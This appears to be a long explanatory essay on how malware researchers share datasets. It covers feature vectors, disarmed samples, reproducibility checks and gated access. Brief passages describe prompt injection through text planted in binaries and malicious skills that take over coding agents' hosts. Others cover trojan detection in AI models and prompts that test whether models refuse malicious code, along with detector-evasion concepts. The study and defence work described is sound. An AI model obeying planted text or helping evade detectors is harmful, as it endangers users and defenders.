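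A reader can tell from such a record that a program copies files or connects to the internet, but not how it does so. Someone could ask an AI coding model to write a program that uses the same functions, but the record would contribute very little to the result. The malware family's name, which the record often includes, would probably help more, since antivirus companies publish detailed analyses of well-known families.

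Full strings can reveal much more, because malware may contain passwords, server addresses or the name of an intended victim. EMBER2024 avoids this by counting pattern matches instead of copying the text, so a reader learns that a program contains something like a Bitcoin address but not the address itself. A team should search full strings for such details before publishing them.

The remaining use of a feature dataset is as training data. Labeled vectors are all an attacker needs to build a stand-in detector to practice against in private. Rosenberg, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Generating End-to-End Adversarial Examples for Malware Classifiers Using Explainability*, found that the features that matter most to a stand-in tend to matter to an unseen detector too. EMBER2024 also includes 14 trained classifiers, so an attacker can skip the training, though releasing weights is a separate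 decision from releasing features.

Researchers published *WinAPI-AdvMal*, the dataset behind the study *Learning to Look Benign*, for making malware look like a particular kind of harmless program and for testing detectors against the result. It records which of 2,713 Windows functions each of 3,799 programs imports. Of those programs, 678 are malicious. The dataset contains none of the programs themselves, and the researchers anonymized the file names.

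Making vectors harder to reverse would not stop attackers from training stand-in detectors, because any data good enough for training a detector works for attackers as well as defenders. The only options are to gate the data or accept the risk.

Accepting the risk is reasonable for academic datasets. Joyce and colleagues note that real antivirus products combine machine learning with signatures and heuristics (rules of thumb for spotting malware), so a stand-in imitates only part of what they do. A criminal who wants to practice evading detection can get better results by installing the real product. The risk is higher when the labels come from one company's detector, because a stand-in trained on them would imitate that company's product.

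### Disarmed malware

Feature datasets limit researchers to features somebody else chose. Harang and Rudd wanted others to be able to invent new ones, which requires the actual files, so they included 9,919,251 disarmed malicious programs in SOREL-20M. They disarmed the programs by setting two header fields to zero. Windows checks these fields before starting a program and won't run it if they are zero.

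The rest of each program is intact. Sophos AI, the research group that released the dataset with the company ReversingLabs, lists the samples in Amazon's public data registry as "disarmed but otherwise complete files". In its announcement, *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset*, the group says it disarmed the files to prevent "accidental execution". Like the safety catch on a gun, disarming protects a researcher who opens the wrong file by mistake.

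Sophos AI says that restoring a disarmed file would take "knowledge, skill, and time". The knowledge is mostly about how Windows programs are put together, which is publicly documented. Disarming probably stops beginners, but it wouldn't delay a competent malware author for long.

Such a person would rarely need to restore a disarmed file, though. Harang and Rudd list each one under the hash of the original, so anyone with access to a good malware repository can look up the working version.

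Sophos AI defended the release on several grounds:

- Attackers can get malware elsewhere more easily, quickly and cheaply.
- The files are old, and the servers they contact have probably gone.
- Antivirus companies should recognize nearly all of them, and can use the hashes to catch the rest.
- A shared dataset would let researchers compare detectors fairly, as ImageNet, a huge public collection of labeled pictures, did for image recognition.
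- The security industry agrees that releasing attack tools responsibly helps defenders.

The first reason is the strongest and probably justifies the release by itself. VirusShare alone has four times as many malicious files, and they aren't disarmed.

The second reason is weaker than it sounds. The newest files were 20 months old when the dataset came out in December 2020, but Sophos AI only expects their servers to be gone. Some of the ransomware, worms and file infectors in the collection can also do damage without contacting a server. The third reason is also an expectation, but a safer one, because ReversingLabs' scanners had already examined the files.

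The claim about the industry is the least convincing. Security professionals have argued about releasing attack tools for decades, and Litvak found published tools in a lot of criminal malware. The claim is also irrelevant here, because a collection of old malware isn't a tool for testing defenses.

Disarming also makes the malware less useful to researchers, who can't run it to study how it behaves. Training a detector on the files is tricky too, because SOREL-20M omits the harmless programs and researchers have to supply their own. All the malware then has zeros in two places where normal programs don't, so a careless team could build a detector that looks perfect but only detects the zeros. Sophos AI avoided this problem in the header data it supplies by extracting the data before altering the files.

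### Removing the header instead

Five years earlier, in 2015, Microsoft took a stronger precaution by removing the header from each program it released for a public contest to sort malware into nine families. The release contained nearly half a terabyte of data on more than 20,000 samples, according to *Microsoft Malware Classification Challenge* (Ronen, Radu and colleagues, 2018). Each sample came as two files, one containing the program's remaining bytes and the other a disassembly, a readable listing of the program's instructions.

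According to *High-resolution Image-based Malware Classification using Multiple Instance Learning* (2023), Microsoft removed the header for "sterility". Microsoft also supplied the bytes as text, so researchers have to convert them before most programs can use them. Many of the files have question marks in place of some bytes, and a few contain only question marks.

Removing the whole header is a much bigger change than zeroing two fields, since the header includes the table of the program's sections. Researchers also lose more. *Malware Classification Based on Image Segmentation* (2024) describes a method that turns each section of a program into a picture, and the researchers had to get the section information from the disassembly. EMBER2024's extractor can fill only 696 of its 2,568 numbers for a Windows program it can't parse, so nearly three quarters of the vector would be blank.

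Neither method hides how the malware works. Microsoft's disassembly shows the instructions to anyone who can read them, and Sophos AI admits that a skilled attacker could learn techniques from its files. Samples are released for study, and disabling them makes them harder to run without making that study harder.

Ronen and colleagues counted more than 50 papers that cited Microsoft's dataset within three years, despite its missing headers. Removing the headers seems to have done little to hinder research on sorting malware into families, but a team that wants to improve on EMBER's header features would find SOREL-20M more useful.

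### How researchers have used EMBER

EMBER has been public for longer than EMBER2024 or SOREL-20M, and its record gives some idea of who uses a features-only dataset. *EMBER* (2018) introduced the first version, which covered 1.1 million files and came with the feature-extraction code and a trained detector. Its makers expected people to use it for attack research as well as defense.

Seven years later, Joyce and colleagues reported that more than 600 publications from over 350 institutions on six continents had cited it. Teachers have used it in courses from high school to graduate school. *Self-Supervised Representations for Binary Program Clustering* (2026) still calls it a "de facto standard" for analyzing Windows programs without running them. SOREL-20M and another malware dataset, BODMAS, use the same features, so researchers can test a detector trained on one dataset against the others.

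Joyce and colleagues sorted a sample of the citing papers by topic, with help from the language model GPT-4o:

| Topic | Share of sampled papers |
|---|---|
| Defensive machine learning, such as malware detection | 36.2% |
| Surveys of other research | 19.8% |
| Other datasets | 19.0% |
| Offensive machine learning, such as evading detectors | 18.1% |
| New model designs or algorithms | 6.9% |

The sample size is not reported, but the percentages fit 116 papers, of which 21 would be offensive. With so few papers, the true share of offensive ones could easily be anywhere from about 12% to 26%. A paper can also cite EMBER without using it.

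Roughly one citing paper in five was about attacks, even though EMBER contains no malware. The table doesn't cover criminals, who don't publish papers, and offensive research isn't necessarily harmful, since researchers often attack detectors to improve them. Still, a team releasing feature vectors should expect some people to use them to practice evasion, which is a more realistic concern than somebody turning the vectors back into malware.

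## How much of a result can be checked without the dangerous files?

A team that publishes feature vectors and hashes releases very little working malware, but it also gives readers less to check, and how much less depends on the claim. Readers could confirm almost every number in Košťál and Jureček's attack on EMBER without opening a malicious file, but they couldn't confirm that an altered file still works, which largely determines whether the attack matters.

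The table lists four claims that a study like theirs might make. Košťál and Jureček did not make the third.

| Claim | Least material that can test it | A mistake it would expose | A problem it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector catches a certain share of malware | Feature vectors, labels and the exact split between training and test files | Test files that were also in the training data | Invented vectors |
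| A certain share of altered files get past it | The altered files' vectors, or the detector's recorded scores | A miscounted result or a badly chosen alarm threshold | Files that get past because they are broken |
| The altered files still work | The files, or execution logs that the authors couldn't have edited | Programs that start but do no damage | Malware that behaves differently on other computers |
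| A new kind of feature improves detection | Raw bytes, or a full record of what each program did | A feature that gives away the label by accident | Poor results on other people's malware |

### Detection accuracy

A reader can check a detector's accuracy by training a new detector on the published vectors and scoring the test files. The reader has to know which files were in the training and test sets, because a different split gives a slightly different accuracy.

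Merilehto rebuilt another team's detector from records of Windows function calls, using his own random splits. His three runs scored 0.868, 0.876 and 0.872, compared with the original team's reported 0.863. The runs differ from each other by nearly as much as their average differs from the original score. They support the original finding but can't show whether 0.863 was exactly right.

Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility*, examined the artifacts of machine-learning papers at the top security conferences. Only 22% of the artifacts specified which data was used for training and which for testing, and only 17% included a trained model.

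A common honest mistake is to test a detector on files it was trained on. Suppose 2,000 of 10,000 malicious test files were also in the training data, and the detector catches 99% of those and 80% of the rest. The reported detection rate would be 83.8%, although the detector catches only 80% of new malware. Anyone with the hashes could find the duplicates in seconds. Slightly modified copies have different hashes, so to find those they would have to look for nearly identical vectors.

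Fraud is harder once the vectors are public, since anyone can retrain the detector and get the real figure. A determined cheat would have to invent vectors too. To catch that, a reader can download some of the original files from a malware repository, run the public feature extractor and compare the results. If the authors faked a share *f* of the vectors and the reader checks *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fake is

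1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 5% of the vectors faked, checking 60 files gives a 95% chance of catching the fraud.

Sharing hashes instead of files works only if a repository has the files. Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*, studied programs recorded on the computers of an antivirus company's customers and found fewer than 10% of them in public sources. For a collection like that, a list of hashes is nearly useless to an outsider.

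### Evasion rates

EMBER missed 18,441 of the 18,750 altered files. A reader can check that figure using only the detector's score for each file, by counting the scores that fall below the alarm threshold. The reader can also try other thresholds, which is useful because Košťál and Jureček reused the threshold from an earlier version of the model.

Authors could report false scores, so the altered files' vectors are better evidence. EMBER's weights are public, so anyone can run the model on the vectors and recompute every score. If the target were a commercial antivirus product, readers wouldn't have its weights and would need the files themselves to repeat the test.

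The scores and vectors don't show whether a file got past the detector because the attack was clever or because the altering program damaged the file. The detector may pass a damaged file because the file can no longer do harm. EMBER2024's vectors record problems in reading a file, so they would reveal some of the damage, but they would not reveal that a well-formed program crashes when it starts.

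Authors can also raise an evasion rate by leaving out the files on which the attack failed. The vectors of the remaining files would look normal. A simple precaution is to publish the hashes of all the original files before running the attack, so that readers can see if any were left out.

### Whether altered malware still works

Somebody has to run an altered file to find out if it still works. Researchers usually do this in a sandbox, an isolated system that records what a program does, and compare the altered file's log with the original's. Publishing both logs is much safer than publishing the malware.

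The logs can be hard to interpret. Kaya and colleagues point out that two runs of the same malware on different computers often have little in common. They also cite an estimate that 40–80% of malware tries to evade sandboxes. A log without malicious activity could therefore mean the alteration broke the program or the program detected the sandbox. The authors should run both versions several times on the same system and publish all the logs.

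Logs are also easy to fake, since an author can edit the text or copy the log of the original malware. Fabricated results in general are hard to spot. In *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, Keita and Homan (2026) print two tables of made-up results and ask readers which is real.

Their proposed solution is a program that watches an experiment as it runs. It records hashes of the code, settings and output, the reported figures, and how hard the hardware worked. An independent service then signs the record:

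σ = Sign(Hash(R))

Here R is the record and σ is the signature. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key, and the check fails if someone has changed even one character of the record. The authors never hold the signing key. The service also counts failed and interrupted runs, which makes it harder to report only the best one.

Keita and Homan have built a working version called K-Veritas, and they acknowledge several ways around it. Authors can run experiments without turning it on, or write a program that keeps the hardware busy and then prints whatever numbers they want. A tampered operating system can also supply false readings. Readers therefore have to trust the signing service and, to some extent, the authors' own computer.

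The program can't confirm which file ran because it never reads the experiment's data, a feature that otherwise seems ideal for malware. An author could therefore run the original malware and claim the log came from the altered file. A version for malware research would have to record each sample's hash. No well-known malware study has used such a system yet.

For now, giving a few files to a trusted outsider is more practical. The formula for catching fake vectors applies here too. If 60 randomly chosen files all work, the outsider can be about 95% confident that at least 95% of the collection works. Košťál and Jureček would have had to share only 60 of their 77,943 altered files for this check. The outsider has to choose the files, because the authors could pick ones they know work.

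### New kinds of features

A researcher who wants to invent new features needs the data they are computed from. Disarmed malware is usually enough for features based on a file's contents, but features based on behavior require a record of what each program did.

The data Merilehto used is a good compromise. For each program, it lists the calls to 59 Windows functions in the order they happened. He could therefore count single calls, consecutive pairs and consecutive triples, and he found the same 2,540 distinct pairs and 5,483 distinct triples as the original team. If that team had released only 59 totals for each program, nobody could have counted the pairs, because totals don't preserve the order. Authors who want others to build on their work should release their data in the least processed form that is safe.

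Less processed data can also reveal when a feature predicts the label only because of how the data was collected. Malware that detects a sandbox often stops early and leaves a short log. Kaya and colleagues found that detectors trained on sandbox logs learn to treat short logs as malicious, although on ordinary computers short logs are no more likely to come from malware. A reader could spot this problem by comparing the lengths of the full logs, but might miss it with only the finished vectors.

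Detectors that had caught about 95% of malware in sandbox tests caught about 17% on customers' computers, at the same false alarm rate of 1%. Short logs were part of the reason, but the customers' files were also harder to classify because the antivirus product's earlier checks had already dealt with the easy ones.

The sandbox data alone could not have shown how large that drop would be. Testing whether a method works elsewhere requires new data, which is an argument for replication rather than for releasing more of the original files. *Scaling Up* (2025) retested a method for recognizing malicious copies of Android apps on 4,076 pairs of apps, ten times as many as in earlier studies. The method's accuracy was low, partly because it kept missing certain malware families.

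### Private access for reviewers

USENIX Security's artifact committee already offers confidential review, which is the simplest way to check more of a result without publishing more. It requires readers to trust the committee's verdict and authors to trust the committee not to leak anything.

Keita and Homan note that a committee's badge for working code shows that the code can produce results, not that it produced the ones in the paper. An author could submit a program that runs well but report figures from a luckier run. Reviewers of a dangerous artifact should therefore reproduce the main figures, since nobody else will be able to.

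The main burden of checking results is labor. Olszewski and colleagues estimate that their study took eight person-years and more than 10,000 hours of computing, although they spent part of their time reading papers that had no artifacts.

AI can do some of this work. In *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs*, Heye, Kindermann and colleagues (2026) gave a language model each artifact's paper, code and instructions, and let it run commands in an isolated environment. The model read each error message and tried again, and it set up 28% of the security artifacts that people had been able to run. When it failed, its log of what it had tried could still save a reviewer time.

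Shared laboratories can also help. For its 2026 meeting, IEEE S&P had reviewers test code on public research infrastructure wherever possible, and they tested more than half of the artifacts on one system, SPHERE. If dangerous files stayed on a system like this, reviewers could run them without downloading copies that might leak, but the operator would have to keep live malware from escaping.

### Hidden test sets and code sent to the data

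When researchers can't share their data, they can ask others to send them programs to run on it. Kaya and colleagues did this because the terms of their customer data forbade them to pass it on. Their system works as follows:

1. They publish the format of the data and offer a separate dataset of sandbox logs to develop with.
2. Another team sends them a trained detector and a program that converts each log into the detector's input.
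3. They run both on the hidden data and return a detailed report.
4. If the team agrees, they add the result to a public leaderboard.

The arrangement is very good for comparing detectors, because every team faces the same test and nobody can train on it. It is less useful for checking the original study. A skeptic could train a standard detector on sandbox logs, submit it and see whether it also scores about 17%. But the original researchers would score it on the same hidden data, so an error in their labels would affect both results.

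Participants have to trust the data's owner to score their detectors fairly and not to copy them. Submitted programs could also be written to leak private data through their results. The owner can reduce that risk by running them without internet access and returning only summary figures.

Repeated submissions also make a hidden test less reliable. Suppose 100 equally good detectors each catch half of all malware, and the hidden set has 1,000 malicious files. Chance alone moves each score by about 1.6 percentage points. If their errors are independent, the top scorer will get around 54% and appear better than the rest. Limiting submissions and keeping a second hidden set for the final ranking both help.

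Hidden data also gets old. The customer data was already six years old when Kaya and colleagues published, and they consider it infeasible for researchers to collect large, up-to-date datasets from real computers.

NIST, the US standards agency, runs a larger test of this kind for programs that look for trojans, which are harmful behaviors that someone has secretly built into an AI model. Contestants submit each program packaged in a container with everything it needs to run. NIST's server runs the container and posts the score, along with any errors. NIST warns that a score applies only to that test's dataset and doesn't measure the program's quality in general.

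In *AI ATAC 1*, a contest funded by the US Navy, evaluators tested commercial malware detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. They delivered each file to a fresh virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the detector installed, and gave the detector 90 seconds to react before the next stage of the test. A vendor doesn't need a copy of the malware for a test like this, but someone has to pay for the machines and staff.

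All of these systems measure how well a submitted program performs. WINE, an older project run by the antivirus company Symantec, let outside researchers ask their own questions. They could study Symantec's records of attacks on customers' computers, but only on the company's premises. Bilge and Dumitraş used WINE to find the 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Anyone who wanted to repeat their analysis needed Symantec's permission, and the company could end the project when it chose. Depending on the data's owner in this way is a serious weakness when the findings might embarrass that owner.

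### Frozen records

Nobody can exactly repeat a test of a commercial AI model after its owner has changed it, which was a limitation of Choi and colleagues' study. But researchers can save every answer and let readers repeat the scoring.

*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies programs containing text that misleads AI systems used to analyze them. Santos-Grueiro wrote harmless test programs instead of using real malware, which allowed him to release them with their source code. He also saved the models' responses and linked them by hash to the programs, the scoring decisions and the final claims.

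With one command, a reader can check an archive of 11,520 responses from the first part of the study, rescore 528 responses from the second, and rebuild the results of the third from 688 saved model calls. This doesn't require an internet connection or an account with an AI company. The release leaves out some material, including the prompts for the first part, so readers can check that part's records but not repeat it exactly.

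This check would expose a scoring bug, a miscounted total or a response that someone changed later. It wouldn't expose invented responses, because a fake record can be hashed too, so readers have to trust that the author saved the models' actual responses. The hashes are more convincing if the author deposits them somewhere public before analyzing the results, so that nobody can replace the records afterward.

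The method requires little, mostly some storage and careful bookkeeping. Košťál and Jureček could have used it to link each original file's hash to the altered file's hash, its feature vector and EMBER's score. Anyone could then have traced the 98.4% back to individual files without receiving any malware.

### Packages in tiers

A team can also prepare several versions of its data and check each one before letting it out. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *From Production SIEM to Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts*, describe how they did this with security logs from a financial company. A SIEM is a system that collects an organization's security logs in one place. The researchers keep three tiers:

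- The raw logs, which never leave the private workspace.
- An anonymized version for research, with a guide to each field and a list of hashes and record counts.
- A smaller package for reviewers or the public, with programs that check its contents.

Before release, the data must pass five checks, which cover privacy, format, problems specific to each source, and whether the logs are still useful for investigating an attack. One program automatically searches for forbidden words and patterns, such as email addresses, and blocks the release if it finds any. The company reviews the data first, and the researchers then process it and inspect it again.

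The logs failed the release check. Among 16,009 anonymized records, the scan found three strings that looked like email addresses, 191 file paths that might contain usernames, and 10,177 occurrences of public internet addresses. About 57% of the distinct names, addresses and similar values appeared only once, which could make a person or computer easier to identify. The researchers kept the logs private and rightly wrote that a "release process that always passes is not a safety mechanism." Few teams report a failed check so openly.

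A second collection, covering 200 security incidents, contained no forbidden patterns. The researchers used it to test whether AI models follow a company's rules when they respond to an attack. Their plan lets a reviewer recompute the results from the anonymized incidents and the models' recorded actions.

Reviewers can't compare the anonymized incidents with the raw logs, so they have to trust the conversion. An automatic scan finds only the patterns it was set up to detect. Anonymization also removes useful detail. Investigators need to recognize the same computer across different logs, but using the same label for it in every log also helps an outsider work out whose computer it is.

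Malware researchers could use similar checks. A program could confirm that no file in a public package will run and that no text contains a password, and stop the release if either test fails.

### How often security results reproduce

These methods should be compared with full release, which often isn't much better. In 2023, Olszewski and colleagues looked at 744 machine-learning papers from the four top security conferences and found artifacts for 298. They spent up to an hour getting each one to work and allowed ten hours for training. They counted a result as reproduced if the code produced a figure within 5% of the paper's.

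Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* on all kinds of papers from four other security conferences, this time accepting figures within 10%. The newest study, *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges* (2026), looked only at artifacts that had earned the highest badge. Ballon (2026) gives its detailed results in *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*.

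| Study | Papers | Artifacts | Artifacts that ran | Papers with reproduced results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2023 | 744 | 298 | 44% | About 8% |
| Olszewski and colleagues, 2025 | 2,009 | 579 | 35% | 3.9% |
| *Measuring Ease of Reuse*, 2026 | Not counted | 97, all with badges | 44% | Not tested |

Most of the papers had no artifact to test, and an hour isn't long to get unfamiliar research code working, so the low percentages do not mean that the other findings were wrong. In the 2023 study, 18% of the artifacts ran but lacked something needed for the comparison, such as a setting or a usable output. One program meant to show a performance gain printed only "DONE!" Only 4% of the artifacts ran and gave clearly different results.

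The 2026 figure is the most discouraging, because a committee had already reproduced the results of all 97 artifacts. Twelve were missing or incomplete, and the researchers set aside another 23 that needed special hardware or software. They got 43 of the remaining 62 to run within an hour, but only 23 of those took less than ten minutes of work. Three artifacts stopped working within four months of passing their evaluation.

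Artifact committees seem to help somewhat. The 2023 study found no significant increase in code availability after the top conferences began introducing them. In the 2025 study, artifacts that went through the committee at ACSAC ran more often than others, but those at WiSec did about as well as artifacts at two conferences without committees.

Danger explains little of the failure, so security research would still be hard to check if every team released its dangerous files. In the 2023 study, researchers withheld data for 269 papers and gave no reason in 243 of them. Confidential data, such as a company's records of malware attacks, accounted for only about 3%.

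### Can AI do the checking?

A good description of a method can sometimes replace the code. *Through the Static* (2025) rebuilt, without the original code, several programs that classify malware by converting it to images. On public datasets, their scores differed from the published ones by −0.029 to +0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is close enough to confirm that the methods work, but not to settle which is best, because competing methods often score within a few hundredths of each other.

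AI agents can now do some of this checking, though the evidence comes from outside security. *Automated Table Reproduction via Code Generation* (2026) used an agent to recreate tables from software engineering papers and found 20 previously unknown errors in the papers or their artifacts. *ReproBridge* (2026) reports that four AI models each reproduced an average of more than 90% of machine-learning results when the code came with a clear guide and a working setup.

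Agents do much worse without the code. In *RECLAIM* (2026), the best agent reproduced 15% of the machine-learning papers whose methods it had to program for itself. The two studies used different papers, so the large gap between their results is only a rough measure of how much having the code helps.

A security team that withholds its attack code therefore makes its results much harder to check automatically. It also hinders a criminal who asks an AI agent to build the tool from the paper, though probably less, because the criminal only needs an attack that works, not one that matches the published success rate. As agents get better at rebuilding methods from descriptions, withholding code will protect people less, and readers will need the code less to check the work.

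## How does restricted access work, and does it hold?

Many teams with a dataset or model too dangerous to post publicly will still share it on request. Applicants usually have to explain who they are and why they want the file, promise not to pass it on, and wait for the owner to decide. These checks verify identity fairly well, but they establish much less about what an applicant will do with the file, and they can't stop anyone else from rebuilding it.

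### One request, from application to download

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are small packages of written instructions and scripts that users add to AI coding agents. A skill runs with all the permissions of the person who installs it. In January 2026 the researchers collected 98,380 skills from two community websites. They ran the 4,287 suspicious ones in isolation, with fake passwords as bait, and confirmed 157 as malicious. One was presented as a calculator but gave an attacker control of the user's computer.

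Anyone can download the labels, the detection rules and the analysis scripts. The malicious skills are behind a gate, and the researchers don't reveal which repositories they came from. To get the skills, an applicant has to:

1. name their institution and give a verifiable email address at a university or security company;
2. describe briefly what research they have in mind;
3. promise not to redistribute the skills;
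4. acknowledge the dataset's remediation status, meaning how many of the skills are still in circulation.

Liu and colleagues review each request themselves. If they approve it, they send a link to a restricted archive, and the link stops working after a set time.

The fourth requirement is unusual but sensible, because the two websites had removed only 147 of the 157 skills when the researchers submitted their paper. Anyone who got the collection then would have had ten attacks that were still online. The websites have since removed or delisted the rest.

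Restricting the skills themselves is also sensible, because a malicious skill works as it stands and a recipient could republish it under a new name in minutes. But the restriction makes the study harder to check. Rerunning the researchers' program now would turn up newer skills instead of the original 157, and a later count found 12.6 times as many skills as in January. An outsider who doubts the original labels therefore has little choice but to apply for access. The paper's abstract describes the dataset as publicly available, but only the labels are.

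### Where other teams put the gate

BODMAS is a collection of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 harmless Windows programs from 2019 and 2020, with three levels of access. The feature vectors are open to everyone, along with each file's hash and malware family. The malware is available on request by email. The team withholds the harmless programs for copyright reasons.

Academics who want the malware must write from a university email address and point to a university web page that shows their name. Company researchers must attach a letter on official letterhead explaining why they need the data. Every applicant must also describe their plans in a few sentences, which don't have to be precise. Successful applicants get access to a Google Drive folder.

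Anyone with access to a good malware repository can use the open hashes to get around this gate. *The MalRadar Dataset* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a collection of 4,534 malicious Android apps on Zenodo, has a public description but restricts the hash list along with the apps. Applicants must state their identity and research scope. Restricting the hashes probably achieves little, because the researchers found the malware through security companies' published reports, which they chose because the reports contain technical details for recognizing it. The restriction also means that a reader who only wants to check whether this collection overlaps with another has to ask permission.

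The safety case is weakest for the gate planned in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026), which covers 1,554 prompts used to test whether AI models refuse to write malicious code. Young and Moody planned to publish the labels and code openly but give the text of the prompts only to "bona fide researchers" who apply. All the prompts came from four collections that were already public, so posting the text again would add almost no risk. The gate may be more useful for legal reasons. Two of the four collections had no explicit license, and Young and Moody promised to remove text within 30 days if its original authors objected. Knowing who has a copy would make it easier to pass on a removal request.

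Some institutions restrict access permanently. AndroZoo, at the University of Luxembourg, holds about 24 million Android app files. Many are ordinary commercial apps, so copyright is a major reason it restricts access. AndroZoo's *Access Conditions* require an application from an institutional email address and a commitment from a faculty member or another permanent employee. Approved applicants receive a personal download key that expires after six months or 500,000 files, whichever comes first, and they have to justify a renewal.

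An access key gives the owner more control than a shared folder, because the owner can count what each person downloads and cut them off. *AndroZoo* (Alecci, Ruiz Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) reports from its logs that 692 people made about 366 million download requests in two years. Other projects can reuse an existing access system. *MiniZoo* (2026), a collection of small apps that run inside larger ones, uses AndroZoo's keys and conditions. But its first release is a single archive, so a limit on the number of files doesn't stop a recipient from taking everything at once.

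The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre has the most formal scheme. It collects posts from hacking forums, records of attacks and some malware, and researchers must sign a legal agreement to get them. Pankow, Hutchings and Clayton (2025), in *A ten-year review of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre*, count 473 scholars at 109 institutions with such agreements. Gating hasn't kept people from using the data. The review found 131 publications based on it, 51 of them by researchers with no affiliation to the centre. Crowder and colleagues, by contrast, found that a typical open security dataset had hardly any reuse.

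The centre also runs PostCog, a website where approved researchers can search the forum posts without downloading the whole database. It is close to hosted access, except that users can export their search results.

Some data can't be shared even under a legal agreement. The centre monitors traffic coming into the university's network, and Clayton (2021), its founding director, explained that this is lawful only because the centre works with the people who protect the network. That legal protection doesn't cover outsiders, however carefully the centre vets them. He suggested releasing extracts or artificial data with the same statistical properties, or having the centre run other people's experiments on its own systems.

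### What the checks can establish

| Check | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional email address | The applicant controls an account there today | That nobody has stolen the account, or that the applicant will still work there next year |
| Page on the institution's website | Somebody of that name works or studies there | That this person sent the request |
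| Letter on company letterhead | Somebody is willing to use the company's name | That the company knows about it, since letterhead is easy to copy |
| Stated purpose | The applicant can describe a plausible project | That the project is real |
| Promise not to redistribute | The applicant knows the rule | That they will keep it |
| Commitment from a supervisor or permanent employee | A second person has a reputation to lose | That this person will keep track of the files |

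An expiring link stops other people from using it later, but it gives the owner no information about the applicant, and the downloaded copy doesn't expire.

Access checks are stronger when combined. Students who want Drebin, an older collection of 5,560 malicious Android apps, must have their advisor request it, and the owners may ignore a request if they can't identify the sender. An impostor would then have to take over a professor's email account or invent a professor with a convincing web page. Owners could make impersonation harder by replying to an address listed on the institution's own website instead of the one in the request.

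The owner still has to decide which institutions to trust. The public list of organizations that received malware from BODMAS includes the Army Engineering University of China's People's Liberation Army and China's National University of Defense Technology. The National University of Defense Technology is also on Drebin's list, as are three Iranian universities. These recipients may well be doing ordinary defensive research, and a government hacking team has little use for old malware. But an owner who wants to refuse foreign militaries needs a rule for that, and neither dataset's published conditions include one.

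How strict the checks need to be depends on whether the material is available elsewhere. A criminal can get common malware from a public collection without faking academic credentials, so even a weak gate is more trouble than the alternative. A program that exists nowhere else needs stronger checks because a criminal has no public source to turn to instead.

### When nobody answers

If nobody answers the requests, gated access amounts to no access. BODMAS shows how easily that could happen. Its first author originally handled the requests, and after he graduated, a notice in October 2023 redirected applicants to a labmate. Someone else will presumably have to take over when the labmate graduates.

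There is no well-known count of how often security researchers answer such requests. The best evidence comes from medicine, where people combining the results of many studies routinely ask the original researchers for data. *Retrieval of Individual Participant Data for Exercise Meta-Analyses* reports one such attempt. Other examples are *Impact of contacting study authors to obtain additional data for systematic reviews*, on tests for liver scarring, and *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children*, on two kinds of parasitic worm.

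| Subject | Requests covered | Supplied data |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise | 29 studies | 8 (28%) |
| Liver scarring | 66 authors | 28 (42%), only 4 of whom sent datasets |
| Soil-transmitted worms | 41 studies | 19 (46%) |
| Schistosomiasis | 14 studies | 2 (14%) |

The exercise study received replies about 20 of the 29 papers, but four respondents no longer had the data and one wanted to be a coauthor. The data that was shared took a median of 64 days to arrive. In the liver study, one respondent's data was stored on a floppy disk.

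The deworming team got data on soil-transmitted worms from 15 of 22 studies conducted after 2000, but from only four of 19 older ones. Malware researchers usually want recent data, so this would affect them less, but anyone checking whether an old result still holds would have the same trouble.

These rates probably don't apply directly to gated security releases. Most of the medical researchers had no process for requests, and someone who has published a form and a list of conditions should do better. But malware requests take more work, because the owner has to vet each requester. A reasonable guess is that a new gate run by its authors works fairly well, then gets steadily worse as they change jobs.

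Institutions last longer but can be slow. In Pankow and colleagues' survey of people who had agreements with the Cambridge centre, 83.3% were satisfied with the application form, but 23.1% were dissatisfied with the response time. One student thought the centre had "forgotten" the application and sent a reminder. The centre attributes some of the delay to legal negotiations with applicants' universities. Because the survey left out applicants who gave up or were turned down, the true level of dissatisfaction is probably higher.

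Owners can prevent the worst failures in handling access requests with little effort. They can use a shared mailbox instead of a student's address, name a successor, and tell applicants how soon to expect an answer. If they can't promise to keep answering requests for several years, they should deposit the files with an institution that can.

### When recipients make copies

Vetting has to work for every recipient, because a single leak can make the files available to everyone. Suppose each of *n* recipients has the same small chance *p* of leaking the files, whether on purpose or through carelessness, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak is

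1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each of ten recipients has an independent 1% chance of leaking the files, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. Drebin lists 157 recipient institutions, which would raise the chance to 79%, or 15% if each had only a 0.1% chance of leaking. Nobody knows the real chance per recipient, and leaks are hard to trace because someone who posts gated files has good reason to do it anonymously. But the overall risk grows with the number of recipients, so a gate that is adequate for ten may be inadequate for hundreds.

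The Cambridge survey provides some evidence of how quickly an owner loses track of recipients. The centre sent 452 invitations to people with current or past agreements, and 74 (16%) bounced. Most of those people have presumably changed jobs. But if they still have the data, the centre can't easily remind them of the rules or ask them to delete it.

Many copies may also go unused. Pankow and colleagues found that researchers had requested the centre's email datasets in 76 agreements, but only two publications had used them. Some of the research under those agreements is unfinished or went into student theses. In other cases, applicants seem to have requested several datasets because they couldn't tell what was in them. Each unused copy adds some risk of a leak without producing research, so a clear public description of the data, perhaps with a few harmless examples, would improve security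 as well as help applicants choose.

### When the output gets out

A recipient can keep every promise and still publish something dangerous. The clearest case is MalwareTotal, a program that disguises malware. Its makers had good reason to share the code only on request. In their tests, it got past two commercial antivirus products 92.63% and 98.52% of the time, compared with 17.33% and 14.93% for a rival program.

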